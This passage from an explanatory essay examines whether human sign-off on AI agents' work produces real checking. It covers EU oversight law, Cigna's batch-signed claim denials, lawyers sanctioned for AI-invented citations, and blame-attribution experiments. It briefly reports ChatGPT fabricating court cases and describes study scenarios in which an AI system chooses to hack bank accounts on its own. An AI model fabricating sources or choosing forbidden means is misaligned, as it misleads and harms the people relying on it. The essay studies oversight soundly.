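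Small experiments could also miss a real effect of the instruction on checking. The instruction in the recruitment experiment raised the responsibility rating by 0.86 points, about 0.7 standard deviations. If feeling responsible causes people to check more, with a correlation of 0.3, the instruction would increase checking by about 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and Kupfer and colleagues had about 30.

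Participants who aren't told they must answer for their decisions may feel accountable anyway. Kupfer and colleagues, citing the 2000 flight study, say that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them. Telling people they are accountable could therefore have a larger effect at work, where someone approving an agent's fiftieth request of the day may not expect anyone to check the decision.

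### Two instructions for the same task

Suppose the manager's agent has prepared 212 payment reminders and is waiting for her approval. Her company could tell her, "You are responsible for the outcome", or "You will explain how you checked this."

The first instruction would probably make her say she felt more responsible, but the evidence gives little reason to expect her to check more. The instruction doesn't specify what to look at, and she may already know that she will get the complaints. If she also knows that the company expects staff to trust the agent, approving the reminders may seem safest.

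The second instruction should lead the manager to check more, because she will need something to tell whoever asks. This prediction comes mainly from research that did not involve AI. Kupfer's third group also expected questions about their reasoning and did not check significantly more, but their instruction also included a statement of responsibility and a legal duty, so it did not test either sentence on its own. The manager might also do the checks that are easiest to describe. Opening ten of the reminders sounds careful but could easily miss the 31 customers who pay in instalments. She might even feel less responsible for a mistake if she had followed the expected procedure.

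The company would have to give the second instruction before she looked at the reminders, because after approving them she would be more likely to defend her decision than to question it. The person questioning her should know enough to recognise a poor check and should not have told her which answer they wanted. The experiments with warnings also suggest telling her how the agent tends to fail, for example by misreading payment terms.

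Researchers could compare the two instructions by planting errors in an agent's work. *The extended hollowed mind* (2025) calls for experiments that vary accountability and measure how often people correct planted AI errors, how much time and effort they spend checking, and how good their evidence is. To test the whole chain from accountability to felt responsibility to checking, researchers would also have to ask participants how responsible they feel, and ask before participants learn whether they missed anything. The question should not mention checking or the law.

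## Does a required human signature put responsibility on the right person?

The manager's company could make her sign for each batch of reminders instead of telling her that she is responsible. Sign-off is meant to let anyone who is harmed know whom to ask, make somebody look at the decision before it does damage, and give an employer or a court a person to hold liable.

A signature can serve some of these purposes and not others. If the manager signs for 212 reminders without opening any, the company has a name on record and someone to discipline, but nobody has checked the reminders. If the screen showed only that 212 reminders were ready, she had no way to find the mistake about instalments. The right person to sign is someone who can find out about a problem and has the power to stop it.

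### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for recruiting staff or scoring people's credit, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The category probably covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that sends payment reminders.

The main rules are in *Article 14* and *Article 26* of the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority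 and support.

Neither article requires a signature on every decision. The closest requirement applies to systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The duties in both articles fall on companies and public bodies, not on the employee who oversees the system, but an employer can still blame that employee.

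These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A model already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

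Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them credit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

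Article 22 covers only *solely* automated decisions, but under official guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, a company can't avoid it just by having an employee sign each one. A decision still counts as solely automated if the employee routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result. Human involvement counts as meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidance gives no minimum review time or rejection rate, so a company can't tell exactly where the boundary lies.

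The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A loan officer's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

The AI Act gives companies less reason to add a person whose role is only nominal. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

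Article 22 could still change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they have to negotiate with the European Parliament. An early draft of their position had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

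In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx checked for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the test or procedure on the bill, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 took about ten seconds.

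Signing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. If the doctors had actually reviewed each one for five minutes, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that it applied to common, low-cost tests and procedures. The company also said that most of the claims PxDx handled were paid automatically and that, because the review took place after treatment, nobody was denied care.

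The last point fairly corrects the idea that a machine was refusing people treatment, though a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill. But the reply does not explain what the doctors' signatures added. The doctors could not have exercised medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. If the matching of codes was reliable enough not to need any, the company could have said openly that software made the decision.

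Patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed, in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, rather than an AI tool, to make the decision when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. Such a law still depends on someone checking how the professionals decide.

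### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments have a basis. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. He was not admitted to practise in the court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing.

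LoDuca told the court he had no reason to doubt his colleague's research. Schwartz said he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented cases after their opponents and the court questioned them.

LoDuca's explanation suggests that he saw the signature as a formality and the research as someone else's job, but the judge did not accept this. In a 2025 case against Walmart, another federal judge fined three lawyers over a filing drafted with an AI tool. The lawyer who had used the tool had to pay $3,000, and two colleagues had to pay $1,000 each because their signatures were on the filing even though they had not reviewed it. The judge thus considered the lawyer who had used the AI most at fault but did not excuse the signers.

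In these cases the signature put responsibility on people who could have prevented the problem. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and refuse to sign if the case does not exist. The opposing side also reads the filing and has a reason to look for mistakes. But a patient who receives a denial letter from an insurer can't see how long the doctor spent on it.

Even so, the threat of sanctions has not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations. By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases involving AI-invented material, many of them from people representing themselves. These cases don't prove that signatures are useless, because lawyers' use of AI also grew and nobody counts the invented citations signers catch before filing.

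### When the signer takes the blame for the system

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

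One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly at fault, because investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety practices, and the company had chosen to rely on one person staying alert for hours while the car drove itself.

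Elish bases her argument on a few well-known accidents, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The courts' treatment of lawyers shows that a signer who takes the blame may deserve it. Elish's concern applies best to someone like the manager who saw only a message that 212 reminders were ready. If the manager signed and her company disciplined her, the company could leave the agent's design, the uninformative screen and the number of daily approvals unchanged.

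In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments and compared them with research on how people work with such systems. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore make a flawed algorithm seem safe to use, while letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

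This fits the Cigna case well, since the signatures let the company present the denials as doctors' decisions. It fits the court filings less well, because no judge thought a lawyer's signature made an invented case acceptable. Oversight rules seem most likely to lend false legitimacy when the organisation that runs the system benefits from the signature and outsiders can't see how the signer reached the decision.

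One reply to Elish and Green is that without a signature, nobody may answer for the harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. If the manager's agent sends threatening emails to 31 customers who have done nothing wrong, she can blame the agent, her company can blame the vendor, and the vendor can point out that the company chose the settings. Requiring a signature prevents this by naming someone in advance.

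That is a good reason to name someone, but not necessarily the employee who clicks "approve". The company could require a signature from the director who chose the agent, decided what the approval screen would show and set the workload. He could fix the screen, even though he could not check each reminder. Green's proposal also moves responsibility upwards. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public could review the decision.

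### Do onlookers blame the person who signs?

A sign-off rule decides who is formally answerable, but customers, colleagues and juries may blame someone else. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied this with groups of four people. One player could choose an equal split, which gave everyone five points, or an unequal one, which gave that player and a second player nine points each and the other two one each. The first player could also let the second player decide. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to get only one point could pay to take points away from others.

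When someone delegated the decision and the second player picked the unequal split, the second player received most of the punishment. The person who had delegated was punished much less than people who picked the unequal split themselves. People also delegated more when they could be punished, so avoiding blame was evidently one of their reasons.

Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman (2013) found that delegating a decision shifts blame even if the delegate can choose only between two unfair splits. When the first player delegated, the delegate received more punishment and the first player received less than when the first player chose directly.

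If the manager has to sign before anything happens, she makes the final choice, as the delegate did in these games, even though she also hands work to an agent. Her company resembles the player who delegated, because it set up the task and decided what she could choose. If onlookers react as the participants did, they will blame her more and the company less because she signed, even if she had little real choice. This supports Elish's argument, although the participants had lost money themselves and were judging other people rather than employees and companies.

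In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, from March 2026, British and American adults judged cases of harm involving an AI system. In the first, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The user did not suggest anything illegal, but the system hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI system an average of 78 and the user 45.

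Later experiments varied who decided what, with between 50 and 90 people reading each version:

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Human told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI told the human to make money by hacking, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
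| AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

People blamed users much less when the users had not chosen the illegal means. But they blamed users who had set a harmless goal (50) about as much as users whose AI system had chosen the goal itself (49). People may therefore assign some blame to a user just for using a system that did harm.

The fourth row is the closest to sign-off, because the human carries out something that an AI system proposed. That human received 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI system that carried out a human's instruction. Onlookers apparently think that a person, unlike a machine, can refuse. But this person knowingly broke into bank accounts, while someone who signs for an agent's work often doesn't know what is wrong with it.

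Users also received less blame when the story included more parties. One experiment split the AI system into two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had set only the harmless goal, blame for the user averaged 28 instead of 50. Another experiment added a developer who had released the system without testing its security. This lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed ratings of the AI system. Real AI agents usually have several components and more than one company behind them, so their users may receive less blame than the first experiment suggests.

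People may mainly blame the machine when an AI agent chooses harmful means on its own, but an AI system can't pay compensation or lose its job. A sign-off rule is meant to make a human answer for the harm even then. None of the stories in the experiments included a user who approved the hacking in advance, so the results don't show whether a signature would shift blame back to the human. A user who read "I will access these bank accounts" and signed would probably get about as much blame as one who had ordered the hacking. The amount of blame for a user who signed without reading is harder to predict.

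### How to tell a check from a formality

Whether a signature reflects a real check depends on what the signer did before signing, and records can capture some of that. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose using such records to classify AI agents at banks. Their scheme has a category for agents whose every important action is approved by a person. An agent belongs there only if the records show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit its proposals and sometimes reject them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in a more autonomous category, whatever its settings are. Like the European guidance on Article 22, the scheme is based on the person's real influence rather than the presence of a signature. It is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues do not test whether its signs identify careless reviewers.

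Review time is most useful as evidence when it is very short. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the Cigna figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not read the files before they signed. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, since they may have left it open while doing something else.

Edit and rejection rates, like the approval rates for Claude Code, are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the agent's proposals are wrong. A reviewer who rejects two payments out of 100 may have rejected two good ones and approved five bad ones. Both rates are also easy to manipulate. A reviewer who is expected to reject 3% of payments can reject some at random, and one who is expected to edit messages can change a comma in every tenth one.

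Planted errors avoid the first of these problems because the company knows which proposed actions are wrong. Hsu and colleagues suggest that companies occasionally insert an incorrect action, record whether the reviewer catches it, and block it before it takes effect. Anthropic used the same method in its test with dangerous commands.

A company needs to plant many errors to learn much about one reviewer. Suppose the manager misses all ten of the errors planted in her work. She may catch nothing, but someone who catches 26% of errors would also miss ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Planting 50 errors would tell the company much more, but if she reviews only a few hundred actions a year, that many planted errors would change the job. She might start looking for the kind of error the company plants and overlook others.

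These measures also need to cover what the signer can see and do. If the manager catches every wrong amount planted in the reminders, she is evidently paying attention to amounts, but she could still miss the 31 customers who pay in instalments if the screen never showed how they pay. The company should therefore test whether a careful person could find each type of error from the information on the screen, and whether reviewers can stop the action by refusing to sign. If a supervisor always overrules her refusals, the signer is in a similar position to the drone overseers who could select only one action, and her signature would make her answerable for someone else's decision.
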